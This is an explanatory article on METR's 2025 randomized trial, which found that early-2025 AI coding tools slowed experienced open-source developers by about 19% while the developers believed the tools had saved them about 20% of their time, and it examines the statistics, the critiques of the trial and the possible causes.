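# Developers' misjudged speedups from AI coding tools

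## What does it mean to misjudge an AI speedup?

AI coding tools use large language models to write, change or explain code at a developer's request. The usual argument for them is that they save time, and the easiest way to find out how much is to ask the people who use them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that gave good reason to distrust their answers. The trial, run at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, compared how long 16 experienced developers took over real work on their own open-source projects, with AI tools on some tasks and without them on others.

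Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI. Going by the trial's averages, it would take about 71 minutes when the developer could use AI. Before starting, developers expected it to take about 46 minutes. After the trial, in which they had used AI for many hours, they estimated that it had taken about 48.

AI increased the time by 19%, but the developers' retrospective estimate, made after the work, was that it had reduced the time by 20%. Their forecast, made before the work, was an average reduction of 24%. The hour is only a convenient unit, since the real tasks averaged two hours. The 19% is also uncertain. In a February update on the trial, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

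### The comparison nobody sees

Developers can misjudge an AI speedup even when they time their work carefully, because they can time each task under only one condition. Suppose a developer fixes a bug in 71 minutes with AI and would have taken 60 minutes without it. The developer knows the first time but can only guess the second, having never fixed that bug without AI. The missing outcome is called a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened on the same task under the other condition.

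In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Paul Holland (1986) called this difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Each unit *u* has two possible outcomes, *Y*ₜ(*u*) with the treatment and *Y*꜀(*u*) without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference, *Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*꜀(*u*), but nobody can observe both outcomes. For an AI speedup, the unit is a task, the treatment is access to AI, and the outcome is how many minutes the task takes.

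There are two ways around the problem. One is to assume that conditions would otherwise have stayed the same. A person who flicks a light switch feels sure that it turned on the light, because the room was dark a moment ago and would presumably have stayed dark. This works only if an earlier trial doesn't affect a later one, a condition Holland calls causal transience. Programming violates it badly, because someone who has already fixed a bug knows where it is, so doing the job again without AI would mostly measure memory. The other way is to compare today's task with other tasks that seem similar. People reason like this all the time, often without going wrong. But the developer can't check whether the remembered tasks really were similar, and can form a false belief about speed without noticing anything wrong.

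The other way is to give up on the single task and estimate an average. If some tasks get the treatment and others do not, the mean of the first group minus the mean of the second estimates the average effect, provided that the two groups were alike to begin with. Random assignment is what makes them alike. When a coin flip decides which tasks a developer may use AI on, neither the difficulty of a task nor the developer's enthusiasm for it can steer it into one group. Chance differences remain, but they tend to shrink as the number of tasks grows, and the tasks done without AI can then stand in for the afternoons that never happened. Becker and colleagues had developers list their tasks first and flipped the (simulated) coin afterwards. The quantity they were after comes down to a time ratio:

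time ratio = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed

The tools save time if the ratio is below 1 and add time if it is above 1. The trial's ratio was 1.19.

This ratio doesn't measure whether AI helped a particular person with a particular bug. It measures the effect of having access to AI, which is slightly different from the effect of using it. In about one in six of the screen recordings that the researchers labelled from tasks where AI was allowed, the developer didn't use it.

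### Tasks and tools

In open-source software, a task usually begins as an issue, an entry in a project's list describing a bug to fix or a feature to build. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the shared code. In a code review, another contributor then reads and tests the changes and may ask for more before the project accepts them. Becker and colleagues give an example from pandas, a widely used Python library for handling data. The issue was that pandas sometimes returned correlations above 1, the highest value possible. The pull request limited the values to the range from −1 to 1, and the reviewer asked whether other functions needed the same fix. The trial counted the minutes of active work before and after review, but not the days a developer may spend waiting for a reviewer.

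The tools come in three kinds. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. For example, after the opening line of a function named `add_two_numbers`, it might suggest the line that returns the sum. A chat tool answers questions and produces code on request, in a web browser or inside the code editor. A coding agent takes an instruction and works through many steps with little further input, searching the project's files, editing them, running the code and fixing what fails. Most developers in the trial used Cursor, a code editor that offers all three.

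The kind of tool probably affects how easily a developer can imagine doing the work without it. A developer who accepts a suggested line was about to type it and has a fair idea of how long that would have taken. But when an agent returns a large batch of edits, the developer has to imagine a whole stretch of work, including the approaches that would have failed.

### The same effect on different scales

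People describe speedups in at least three ways, which give different numbers for the same speedup. The time ratio is the time a task takes with AI divided by the time it takes without AI. The percentage change in task time is the time ratio minus 1, and the speed multiple ("2x as fast") is 1 divided by the time ratio.

| | Time ratio | Change in task time | Speed | A 60-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
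| Developers' forecast | 0.76 | 24% less | 1.32x | 46 min |
| Developers' retrospective estimate | 0.80 | 20% less | 1.25x | 48 min |
| Measured in the trial | 1.19 | 19% more | 0.84x | 71 min |
| Twice as fast | 0.50 | 50% less | 2x | 30 min |
| Three times as fast | 0.33 | 67% less | 3x | 20 min |

People often mix these scales in everyday language. "20% faster" could mean 20% less time or 1.2x the speed, which is only 17% less time. Becker and colleagues concede that their own use of "speedup" is a mild abuse of language, because the word properly refers to a rate and their figures are changes in time. In a May note on how AI shifts people between tasks, METR (2026) instead divides the time before AI by the time with it. Cutting a set of tasks from eight hours to six then counts as a 33% uplift, although it saves 25% of the time.

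This matters because the trial's questions used different scales. For the forecast, developers estimated how long each task would take without AI and with it. In the exit survey, they gave a single multiple for the whole experiment, where 2 meant AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 meant it had made them twice as slow.

Multiples are treacherous to average. Imagine two developers with equal amounts of work, one of whom answers 2 and the other 0.5. The average multiple is 1.25, apparently a healthy speedup. Convert each answer to a time ratio first and the values are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, but now that means 25% more time. The same two answers yield opposite conclusions. (On a logarithmic scale they cancel out, as one would want, and the trial's main estimate of the measured effect does come from a regression on logarithms.)

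Respondents may not convert reliably between scales either. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) asked two questions about the value of people's work with and without AI. The answer to one should have been roughly the reciprocal of the answer to the other, but the answers disagreed by a meaningful amount. Such errors can shift a reported speedup noticeably, but they seem unlikely to turn a perceived slowdown into a 20% saving, because the exit survey spelled out which numbers meant faster and which meant slower.

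### Measuring the misjudgment

The simplest measure of the error is the perception gap, the difference between the retrospective estimate and the measured change in task time. The developers estimated a change of −20% and the trial measured +19%, so the gap is 39 percentage points. METR gives 40 points in the text of its survey report, which looks like rounding, and "over 40" in a footnote. The footnote would better fit the developers' forecast, which missed by 43 points. The uncertainty in the measurement matters far more than these discrepancies. If the true slowdown were only 2%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the gap would be 22 points, and the developers would still have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

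The same misjudgment looks smaller in percentage points as tools improve. Suppose a tool cuts a 60-minute task to 18 minutes, but the developer believes it takes 12. The developer thinks the tool saves 80% of the time when it saves 70%, so the gap is 10 points, about a quarter of what the trial found. Yet the developer is still underestimating the time the task takes by a third, and will promise five such tasks in an hour, which is only enough time for just over three.

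The belief factor, which is the believed time ratio divided by the true one, avoids this problem. A value below 1 means that the developer overrates the tool. The factor is about 0.67 both for the trial (0.80 ÷ 1.19) and for the example of the faster tool (0.20 ÷ 0.30). So the perception gap can narrow from one generation of tools to the next without people becoming better judges.

A belief factor of 0.67 could reflect either of two mistakes. A developer may think that the work with AI took 48 minutes when it took 71. Or the developer may know that it took 71 minutes but think it would have taken 89 without AI, since 71 is 20% less than 89. The exit survey asked about AI's effect, not about minutes, so its answers cannot show which mistake developers made. But the developers recorded their working time on every task, so it seems likelier that they overestimated the time they would have needed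 without AI, at least if they remembered what they had recorded.

### Direction, size and ranking

A developer can be wrong about the direction of the effect, believing that AI saves time when it slows them down. On average, developers in the trial made this mistake. But Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed 75% of them, so the other quarter may have been right to believe in a speedup. Those individual estimates are shaky because they are based on about 15 tasks per person.

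Misjudging the size of a speedup is less serious than misjudging its direction. Someone who believes a tool halves the time a task takes, when it saves only a tenth, is still right to use it as far as time goes. But they will make bad plans, so deadlines will slip, and a manager may pay for time savings that never appear.

Errors of ranking are mistakes about which tasks AI helps with most. A developer might think that AI is very helpful for restructuring old code and useless for writing tests, when the reverse is true. A developer who ranks tasks correctly has relative calibration, even if they misjudge how much AI helps overall. They only need to apply a general discount to all their estimates, which wouldn't fix a wrong ranking.

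The trial's developers did rather well at ranking tasks by how much AI would help. Where they forecast that AI would save a third of the time or more, it did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as their forecasts became less hopeful. But the trial was too small to show much about subsets of tasks, as Becker and colleagues warn. The evidence also covers only forecasts, because each developer gave a single overall estimate in the exit survey, which can't show how they ranked tasks afterward. Forecast and actual times correlated at about 0.6, but this shows that developers could tell long tasks from short ones, not that they could tell where AI helps.

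These errors of memory matter because they affect which tools people choose. People cannot choose by measured effects, for the reason Holland gave, so they go by the benefit they believe in. METR similarly says that people divide their working time among tasks according to the uplift they perceive.

The trial's instructions left developers free to use as much or as little AI as they found helpful, including none. Access to AI still slowed them down, even though developers who wanted to work fast could have stopped using it once they noticed it was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues suggest that over-optimism may have led the developers to overuse the tools. People can also like a tool for reasons other than speed, and one developer remarked that working with AI felt like less effort. But someone who overrates AI this much, and uses it whenever it seems quicker, will use it on some tasks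 that would have gone faster by hand.

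## What did METR's 2025 trial do and find?

Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, recalls in LeadDev's *AI doesn't make devs as productive as they think, study finds* (2025) that the team thought it would probably see an obvious speedup, perhaps 20% or 50%, or even a doubling of speed. A surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a mistake, so the details of the trial's design matter more than usual.

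### The developers and their tasks

Becker and colleagues wanted developers who already knew their code well, and looked for them through professional contacts, on Reddit, and among active contributors to popular open-source projects on GitHub. Of the 51 developers who filled in an interest survey, about 20 had enough experience and could take part, and several of those dropped out early. The researchers also excluded the work of three developers, two because their projects had stopped development and one because he or she had cheated widely on the first set of tasks.

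The 16 who remained had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits (saved changes) to them. The projects included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

The researchers paid developers $150 an hour for 20 to 40 hours of work. Each developer first listed at least ten tasks, splitting larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. About half of the tasks had no entry in the project's issue list, but all were changes the developer wanted to make anyway, and all went through the project's usual review.

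For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take without AI and how long it would take using AI "to the best of your ability". The researchers flipped a simulated coin to allow or forbid AI only after the developer had written down both forecasts.

Because the task list was fixed before developers learned which tasks allowed AI, they couldn't change what counted as a task. Otherwise, someone with AI might have split one job into three small ones and appeared to finish tasks faster without getting more done. Developers could still choose how thoroughly to do each task. The early forecasts also matter for the statistics.

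### Working with and without AI

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked. Most used Cursor Pro, for which the researchers provided subscriptions. Nearly all the developers (93%) had used chat tools such as ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor, so each had a half-hour call with the researchers. To pass the call, they had to get Cursor's agent to change a file in their own project, accept the change and undo it.

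Developers usually used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made by the AI company Anthropic. They finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude 4 Opus came out. The result is therefore about tools that were close to the best available in early 2025.

When AI was forbidden, developers could not use any generative AI, including language-model autocomplete tools such as GitHub Copilot. They could still use search engines, even those that run AI in the background.

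Developers reported their own working time on each task and usually recorded their screens. Hired labellers watched 143 hours of video, 29% of all the working time, and noted what the developer was doing at a resolution of about ten seconds. In 3 of the 54 labelled recordings from tasks that forbade AI, the developer used it anyway, at least once apparently by accident. Such violations make the two conditions more alike, so they would tend to shrink the measured effect rather than create one.

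### From task times to the 19%

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The simplest analysis, dividing the average time for AI-allowed tasks by the average for the others, gives a slowdown of 34%. This is well above 19%, partly because of chance in how tasks were randomly assigned.

The tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder. Before the assignment, developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. A difference this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, so it doesn't suggest a problem with the randomization, but it does make AI look worse than it was.

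Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which estimates how the time changes with AI among tasks of similar forecast length:

log T = a + b·AI + d·log F + e

*T* is the time the task took. *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for the task's difficulty. The constant *a* sets the general level, and *d* describes how actual times scale with the forecasts. If *d* is 1, a task with twice the forecast takes twice as long. The last term, *e*, is everything else that affected the time, such as a bug that turned out to be trivial.

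The number of interest is *b*, the difference that access to AI makes to the logarithm of the time. Adding on a logarithmic scale is the same as multiplying on an ordinary one, so exp(*b*) is the time ratio, and the percentage change in task time is

S = exp(b) − 1

A 19% slowdown corresponds to a *b* of about 0.174, since exp(0.174) is about 1.19. The model treats the effect as proportional, so the slowdown adds about 4 minutes to a 20-minute task and 23 minutes to a two-hour one. This makes more sense than adding the same number of minutes to every task, because the tasks ranged from minutes to hours.

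Including the forecast in the regression corrects for the slightly harder tasks on the AI side and removes a lot of noise. Without it, the much larger differences between easy and hard tasks could easily hide the effect of AI. The forecasts can't introduce a bias, because the developers made them before anyone knew which tasks would allow AI. If they had rated the difficulty afterwards, someone who had just lost an hour to an AI agent's mistakes might have remembered the task as a hard one, and the regression would then have attributed part of the slowdown to the task's difficulty.

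Difficulty seems to account for most of the difference between 34% and 19%. As a rough check, dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts (116 ÷ 106) gives about 1.22. The rest of the difference probably comes from the logarithms, which give a few very long tasks less weight than a plain average does.

This second part isn't obviously an error in the 34%. Treating exp(*b*) as a ratio of average times assumes, as Becker and colleagues note, that the leftover term *e* behaves the same way with and without AI. If AI instead made most tasks a little slower and a few much slower, 19% would describe the typical task fairly well but understate the extra hours a developer works over a month.

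The 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39% implies a standard error of about 0.079 for *b*. The estimate is therefore a little over two standard errors from zero, which narrowly passes the conventional test for statistical significance. It is about five standard errors from the 20% saving that the developers believed they had made. The trial is thus much stronger evidence that AI did not save these developers 20% of their time than that it slowed them down at all, and the existence of a perception gap depends mostly on the first claim.

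### What developers and experts believed

The 24% saving that developers forecast comes from the 246 pairs of estimates they made at the start, which averaged about 112 minutes per task without AI and 85 minutes with it.

The retrospective estimate of 20% has a much thinner basis, namely the one speed multiple that each developer gave in the exit survey. Becker and colleagues took a weighted average of these answers,

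r̄ = Σ nᵢrᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢ

where *rᵢ* is a developer's answer and *nᵢ* is the number of tasks that developer completed. The most productive participant completed 28 tasks and the least productive 2, so one answer counted 14 times as much as the other.

Becker and colleagues describe *rᵢ* as a ratio of times but don't specify whether they turned each speed multiple into a time ratio before averaging. Averaging the multiples first would give a larger apparent saving, unless all the developers answered alike. The 20% summarizes 16 overall impressions, given in exit interviews that took place between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task. The 24% and 20% figures come from different questions, so little can be inferred from the small drop between them, including whether experience had made people slightly more realistic.

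While the trial was still running, the researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result. On average, 34 economics experts predicted that AI would reduce task time by 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The experts had read a description of the trial's design and the projects, and could earn up to $50 (in some cases $100) for an accurate answer. Their predictions were still less accurate than the developers' own. The economists expected tasks to take 0.61 times as long with AI as without it, and the actual ratio was nearly twice that.

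The experts even had some reason to be cautious, because their instructions included a preliminary figure showing that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor before. The true share was 44%.

### Does the slowdown depend on how one counts?

The developers reported their own task times, but screen recordings support those reports. When Becker and colleagues used the length of the recordings instead, they found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the reported times for the same tasks. The trial's main lesson is that developers' reports can be badly wrong, but reporting a task time only requires developers to say how long they spent, not to estimate how long the task would have taken without AI.

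They repeated the analysis in a number of other ways:

| Version of the analysis | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Main regression | 19% |
| Plain ratio of average times | 34% |
| Length of screen recordings, on tasks that had them | 25% |
| Extreme assumptions about missing review work | 14% and 23% |
| Without 25 early tasks randomized by another method | 20% |
| Only developers with comparable code editors in both conditions | 24% |
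| Only developers who finished every task that forbade AI | 42% |
| Only developers who finished every task that allowed AI | 21% |
| Only developers who left no task unfinished in either condition | 21% |

Nobody had reviewed 27 of the tasks by the end of the study. For these, the researchers filled in the average time developers spent on changes after review, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. To test how much this mattered, they also assumed an hour for one condition and no time for the other, and then the reverse. Both assumptions are far from the averages, but developers were still slower with AI in each case.

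METR also tried regressions without the forecast, with the forecast for AI-assisted work instead, and with a separate baseline for each developer. It reported similar results from all three.

Unfinished tasks are harder to deal with. If developers skipped hard tasks when they couldn't use AI, the tasks they finished without it would be easier, and AI would seem to slow people down even if it had no effect. Three developers left a total of 7 tasks without AI unfinished, and four left a total of 6 tasks that allowed AI. When the researchers removed the three, the slowdown rose to 42%, whereas this explanation predicts a fall. The jump also suggests how unstable the estimates become when a few people are removed from a sample of 16.

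Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard. The developers said the ban on AI had not influenced their decisions, and the researchers reviewed the tasks and found no sign that it had. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because whether a task seems too hard can depend on the tools available. Altogether, about one in eight tasks were left out of the results.

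A cruder check is to count the developers whom AI apparently slowed down, who were 12 of the 16 (75%). If AI made no difference and each developer's estimate were equally likely to fall on either side of zero, at least 12 would appear slower about 4% of the time. So the slowdown doesn't seem to come from one or two extreme cases. But all of these checks use the same data, so their agreement can't rule out a problem that affects them all.

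One such problem is that developers may expand a task when they have AI. They might add extra tests or tidy up nearby code because AI makes it easy, and so spend longer but also produce more. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16) and more lines can mean wordier code. However, developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than those who said it had not. Becker and colleagues take this as evidence against the explanation, but they note that it relies on the developers' own reports and leave the question open, which seems right.

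### Objections to the statistics

The most common complaint about the trial is that it had only 16 participants. Simon Willison, a software developer who co-created the web framework Django, told LeadDev that he found the research very credible despite its small sample. The sample size matters more for some questions than for others.

The 246 tasks provide a reasonable amount of data on how AI affected *these* developers, but far less on how it affects developers in general, because tasks by the same person on the same project resemble one another. The main confidence interval treats the tasks as separate observations. Becker and colleagues justify this by saying that they assigned AI use task by task and did not draw the developers at random from a larger population. They got similar intervals when they allowed for similarities among a developer's tasks.

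A two-stage bootstrap gave a somewhat wider interval. This method simulates repeating the study by drawing 16 developers at random from the original 16, with repeats allowed, and then drawing tasks from each in the same way. The main interval starts at +2%, so widening it only slightly would make it include zero. For other experienced open-source developers, the slowdown is probably best treated as likely rather than established.

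The computer scientist Ben Recht raised more fundamental objections in *Are Developers Finally Out of a Job* (2025), published the day after the release. He dislikes calling the study a randomized controlled trial because the same 16 people worked under both conditions, with no separate control group. This objection seems to be mostly about labels. The tasks done without AI serve as the control group, and having the same people in both conditions removes differences in skill that would otherwise take a much larger sample to average out.

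Recht's stronger objection is that work on one task may have affected how long others took. Averaging over random assignments works cleanly only if the time for each task depends on whether AI was allowed for that task and not on what happened with the others, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). But developers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI, and sometimes worked on several at once. They might have been tired by the fourth task in a row, or have become better with the tools after eight tasks.

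Tiredness would bias the comparison only if developers systematically did one kind of task first. Becker and colleagues suggest that people might do the tasks without AI while they are fresh and leave the ones with AI for later, which would make AI look slow even if it helped. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers didn't see everyone's whole working day and concede that they can't fully exclude it. They had told prospective participants that they would slightly randomize the order, but dropped the idea before the work began. Randomizing would have answered the objection but made the work less natural.

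The researchers found a similar slowdown when they left out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks from each developer, so initial unfamiliarity with the tools doesn't explain the result. But this analysis can't show what would happen after hundreds of hours of practice.

Recht also objects that the regression assumes the same proportional effect for everyone and treats the leftover variation as independent from task to task. The first assumption is certainly false, but because the researchers assigned AI at random, *b* still estimates an average effect on the logarithm of the time, even if some developers gain and others lose. Dependence between tasks is a bigger problem because it can make the confidence interval too narrow.

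Recht would have been content with the average times and standard deviations in each condition. The plain averages give the larger slowdown of 34%. He also asked for the data so that others could run their own checks, and METR has since made the full dataset public. Recht doubts that this design can give a precise estimate of the speedup, but he agrees that people are far too optimistic about what the tools do for productivity.

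Other objections concern how people behave in a study. The trial could not be blinded, because developers knew when they were using AI. Several said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. At the end, the researchers asked developers whether they had used AI as they normally would, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. Becker and colleagues see no clear effect, although their chart's caption describes a greater slowdown among those who experimented or used AI as much as possible. If the study did encourage overuse, part of the 19% slowdown would not occur in ordinary work.

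Developers were paid by the hour, which gave them no reason to hurry. This applied whether or not they could use AI, so it could distort the comparison only if they dawdled more with AI. The researchers decided against a bonus for each finished task because it would have rewarded developers for splitting their work into smaller pieces or lowering their standards. They expect hourly pay had little effect beyond encouraging people to take part.

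The developers who get the most out of AI may also have stayed away, since participants had to give it up on half their tasks. No one raised this concern with the researchers during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that it made them unlikely to join another such study. This became a serious problem in METR's later trial.

### What the researchers do not claim

Rush told LeadDev that the researchers would discourage anyone from reading the results as "AI slows down developers". The developers in the trial knew their code unusually well, and their projects were unusually large and old, with unusually strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues think both facts contributed to the slowdown, and that their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They don't claim their participants represent most software developers, and they studied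 no other occupation.

Even on these projects, the tasks were not a perfect sample of the work. One developer described them as the usual tasks, but "sampled from the small end". The tasks also excluded reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. It isn't clear whether this selection made AI look more or less helpful, because small, well-defined tasks ought to suit AI but are also the ones an expert can finish quickly alone.

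The trial also does not rule out that the tools of early 2025 could have helped these developers. Developers with much more practice might have done better, as might those using a tool adapted to their project or one that spent more computation on each request. Some participants were probably faster with AI even in the trial.

Becker and colleagues thought that AI tools might soon speed up work in this same setting. They cited preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own could often write the core of a solution to tasks from several of the same projects, but left out documentation or important tests or broke the project's style rules. Within days of the study's release, Becker told LeadDev that the same developers might already be faster with the newest tools.

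## Why did AI tools slow these developers down?

Random assignment can show that access to AI lengthened the work, but not why. Becker and colleagues therefore listed 21 features of the developers, projects, tools and experiment that might have contributed to the slowdown. They checked each against surveys, interviews, developers' notes, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks.

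| Verdict | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Probably contributed (5) | Over-optimism about AI; familiarity with the code; large, complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse encouraged by the experiment; unusual tasks; tasks that grew with AI; the order of tasks; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; poor first drafts of pull requests; weak skills with AI tools; waiting for AI; failure to get the most out of the models |
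| Probably did not contribute (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or not using AI; unfinished tasks; the measure of time; the choice of statistical method; outdated models |

Unreliable output makes work with AI slower. Developers who know the code well also work faster without AI, which leaves it less time to save. Both raise the ratio of time taken with AI to time taken without it. Over-optimism may have contributed by keeping developers using AI when it slowed them down.

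### How reliable is the sorting?

To test whether AI's effect differed between two groups of tasks, the researchers added two terms to their regression:

log T = a + b₁·AI + b₂·X + b₃·(AI × X) + d·log F + e

*X* is 1 for tasks in one group, such as those a developer knew well, and 0 for the rest. The change in task time is exp(*b*₁) − 1 when *X* is 0 and exp(*b*₁ + *b*₃) − 1 when *X* is 1, so *b*₃ reflects how this change differs between the groups.

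A rough calculation shows that 246 tasks are too few to detect such differences unless they are large. The standard error for the whole trial was about 0.079. If the tasks split into equal halves, the error is about 0.11 for each half and 0.16 for the difference between them. To pass the usual significance test, the difference would have to be about 0.31, for example a 2% slowdown in one half and a 39% slowdown in the other. Smaller differences could matter a lot in practice without being statistically significant.

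Testing many causes also produces false positives. Even if none of them mattered, twenty comparisons would yield about one "significant" result on average. Becker and colleagues call their analysis speculative and warn against relying on any single part of it. Factors marked "unclear" in the table may therefore still have had large effects.

### Familiar code

For the second half of the tasks, developers rated in advance their experience with that type of task, from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5. One developer, who maintained a very specialised part of the code, said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

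Developers also rated how much they would need to look things up, and Becker and colleagues report a larger slowdown on tasks that required little looking up. But they describe the scale inconsistently: developers gave a 3 to tasks they could do entirely from memory, yet scores above 2 are said to mean a high need for outside resources. This is probably a wording error, but if Becker and colleagues made the same mistake in their analysis, the slowdown was larger on tasks that required more looking up.

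The researchers call this moderate evidence, which seems slightly too strong. The ratings cover only half the tasks, so one group's time ratio would have to be about one and a half times the other's for the difference to be statistically significant. The ratings also describe the type of task rather than the code. Every developer already knew the project, so the study had no newcomers to compare them with.

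Developers said that AI helped with unfamiliar work. One was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when, for example, a developer saves a change) for the first time and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. That is plausible, but the trial showed that people get this kind of estimate wrong.

### Large projects and unwritten rules

A change to a large project may depend on code in many other files, but a model works with only part of the project at a time. Steve Newman, who questioned the researchers for his analysis *Not So Fast* (2025), suggests that the tools may be partly responsible, because some limit how much code they send to the model, to reduce costs and get faster responses.

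One developer said the AI "introduced as many errors as it fixed" during a refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), and blamed the size of the refactoring. Another said the tool had started editing unrelated parts of a long file.

These comments are the main evidence that project size mattered. The average of 1.1 million lines of code is high largely because one JavaScript library, stdlib, has about 8 million. Most of the 14 projects had fewer than a million. Comparing large projects with smaller ones wouldn't settle whether size mattered, because only one or two participants worked on each project, and any difference could just as well come from the participants.

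Old projects also build up unwritten rules. A line of code may look redundant but handle data from an older version, and a model may delete it when the maintainer would know to keep it. One developer described almost this case, saying that "the model doesn't know the data" and that such knowledge is very hard to put into a prompt. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the project a change belongs.

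Unwritten knowledge of a codebase increases the time a task takes with AI relative to the time it takes without it, because experts who have that knowledge work faster alone and the model produces worse output without it. This explanation is convincing, but Becker and colleagues did not measure the effect and rely only on what developers told them.

### Output that needed rework

Some of the evidence that the tools' output was unreliable comes from usage data for the 13 developers who used subscriptions supplied by the researchers. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions that Cursor generated. Newman, who had early access to the study, gives 39% and notes that the count includes autocomplete as well as agents. This makes the rate hard to interpret, because a developer can reject an autocompleted line in a second but may study an agent's edits for ten minutes before discarding them.

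In the exit survey, three quarters of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. All the developers said they had to modify it somehow. One described doing "a lot of simplifying its code". Newman points out that most of these projects have strict style guidelines, which the developers were used to following and the AI tools were not.

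A simple model shows how a tool that is often useful can still cost time. Suppose that writing a piece of code by hand takes *H* minutes. Prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing the result takes *c* minutes. With probability *p* the result is usable after *k* minutes of cleaning up, and otherwise the developer discards it and writes the code by hand. The average time with AI is

c + p·k + (1 − p)·H

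which is less than *H* only if

c < p·(H − k)

If *H* is 30 minutes, *k* is 10 minutes and *p* is 0.4, an attempt saves time on average only if it takes less than 8 minutes. If it takes 12, the work takes 34 minutes on average, 13% longer than by hand, even though every success saves 8 minutes. If the tool worked 80% of the time, the developer could spend up to 16 minutes on an attempt without losing time on average.

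These numbers are invented. Real developers often tried a second or third prompt before giving up, and each attempt added to the time lost. One participant "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the solution by hand.

### Where the time went

The screen recordings show what developers did with the time they saved on coding. The researchers had 128 recordings labelled, then excluded those with forbidden AI use, long broken stretches, or a length that differed from the developer's reported time by more than 20%. This left 74 recordings, 44 from tasks that allowed AI.

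In those 44, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and a somewhat larger share of the time passed with no activity on the screen.

These shares understate the change in minutes, because tasks with AI took longer overall. Newman adjusts for this and finds that developers spent roughly as many minutes as before on testing, debugging and managing versions of the code, but were idle for considerably longer.

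Reviewing and waiting can't explain the whole slowdown. If a one-hour task takes 71 minutes with AI, reviewing and waiting take up 13% of that time, or about 9 minutes, which is less than the 11 minutes added. AI also saved some time on coding and searching, so prompting and idling probably account for much of the remainder, if the recorded tasks were typical.

Newman suggests that developers spent more time idle because waiting for the AI broke their concentration. One developer said he "spends time on Twitter" while the AI works, but another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. The labels separated waiting from unrelated activity, so if a one-minute wait turned into ten minutes on Twitter, most of that time could be labeled as something else. The time lost to waiting may therefore be more than 4%.

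The recorded tasks were probably not typical, however. The researchers had the shorter recordings labelled first, to get through as many as possible, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after a review. According to Newman, the researchers acknowledge that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the breakdown. When AI leads someone into an hour of failed attempts, the recording is long and so was less likely to be labelled. The breakdown may therefore describe ordinary delays fairly well but miss much of what happened when AI use went badly wrong.

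### Was it inexperience with Cursor?

Many readers preferred the simpler explanation that the developers didn't know how to use Cursor, the main tool in the trial. More than half had never used it before. Discussing the paper by Becker and colleagues on his blog, Simon Willison suggested that AI tools have a much steeper learning curve than people expect, and that the developers in the trial were still learning to use them.

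There is little evidence that a lack of basic skill with Cursor caused the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not. Developers also did not clearly improve over their first 50 hours of use, counting time both before and during the trial.

The exception seemed to be the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who took about 25% less time with AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* highlighted this result but warned that one person is not very representative. A second developer later corrected their reported experience, telling the researchers they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks changes the estimate for the experienced group from about 25% less time to about no difference.

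Becker and colleagues reported the correction in a footnote but left their chart unchanged, to treat all developers consistently. Two developers with opposite results are too few to show how experience affects speed. The correction also slightly weakens the comparison below 50 hours, which wrongly included the second developer's tasks.

In a reply that Willison published in the same post, Nate Rush argued that inexperience doesn't explain why this trial came out differently from some earlier studies, which had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools than the developers in this trial. He added that before the result was known, most outside reviewers who worried about experience had asked only about prompting, which over 90% of the developers had done before. He also pointed out that Cursor closely resembles VS Code, an editor most of the developers had already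 used.

Rush also pointed out that people who rely on AI for long enough may become worse at programming without it. Tests of very experienced users would then show a larger speedup even if those users had become no better at working with AI. He agreed that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use.

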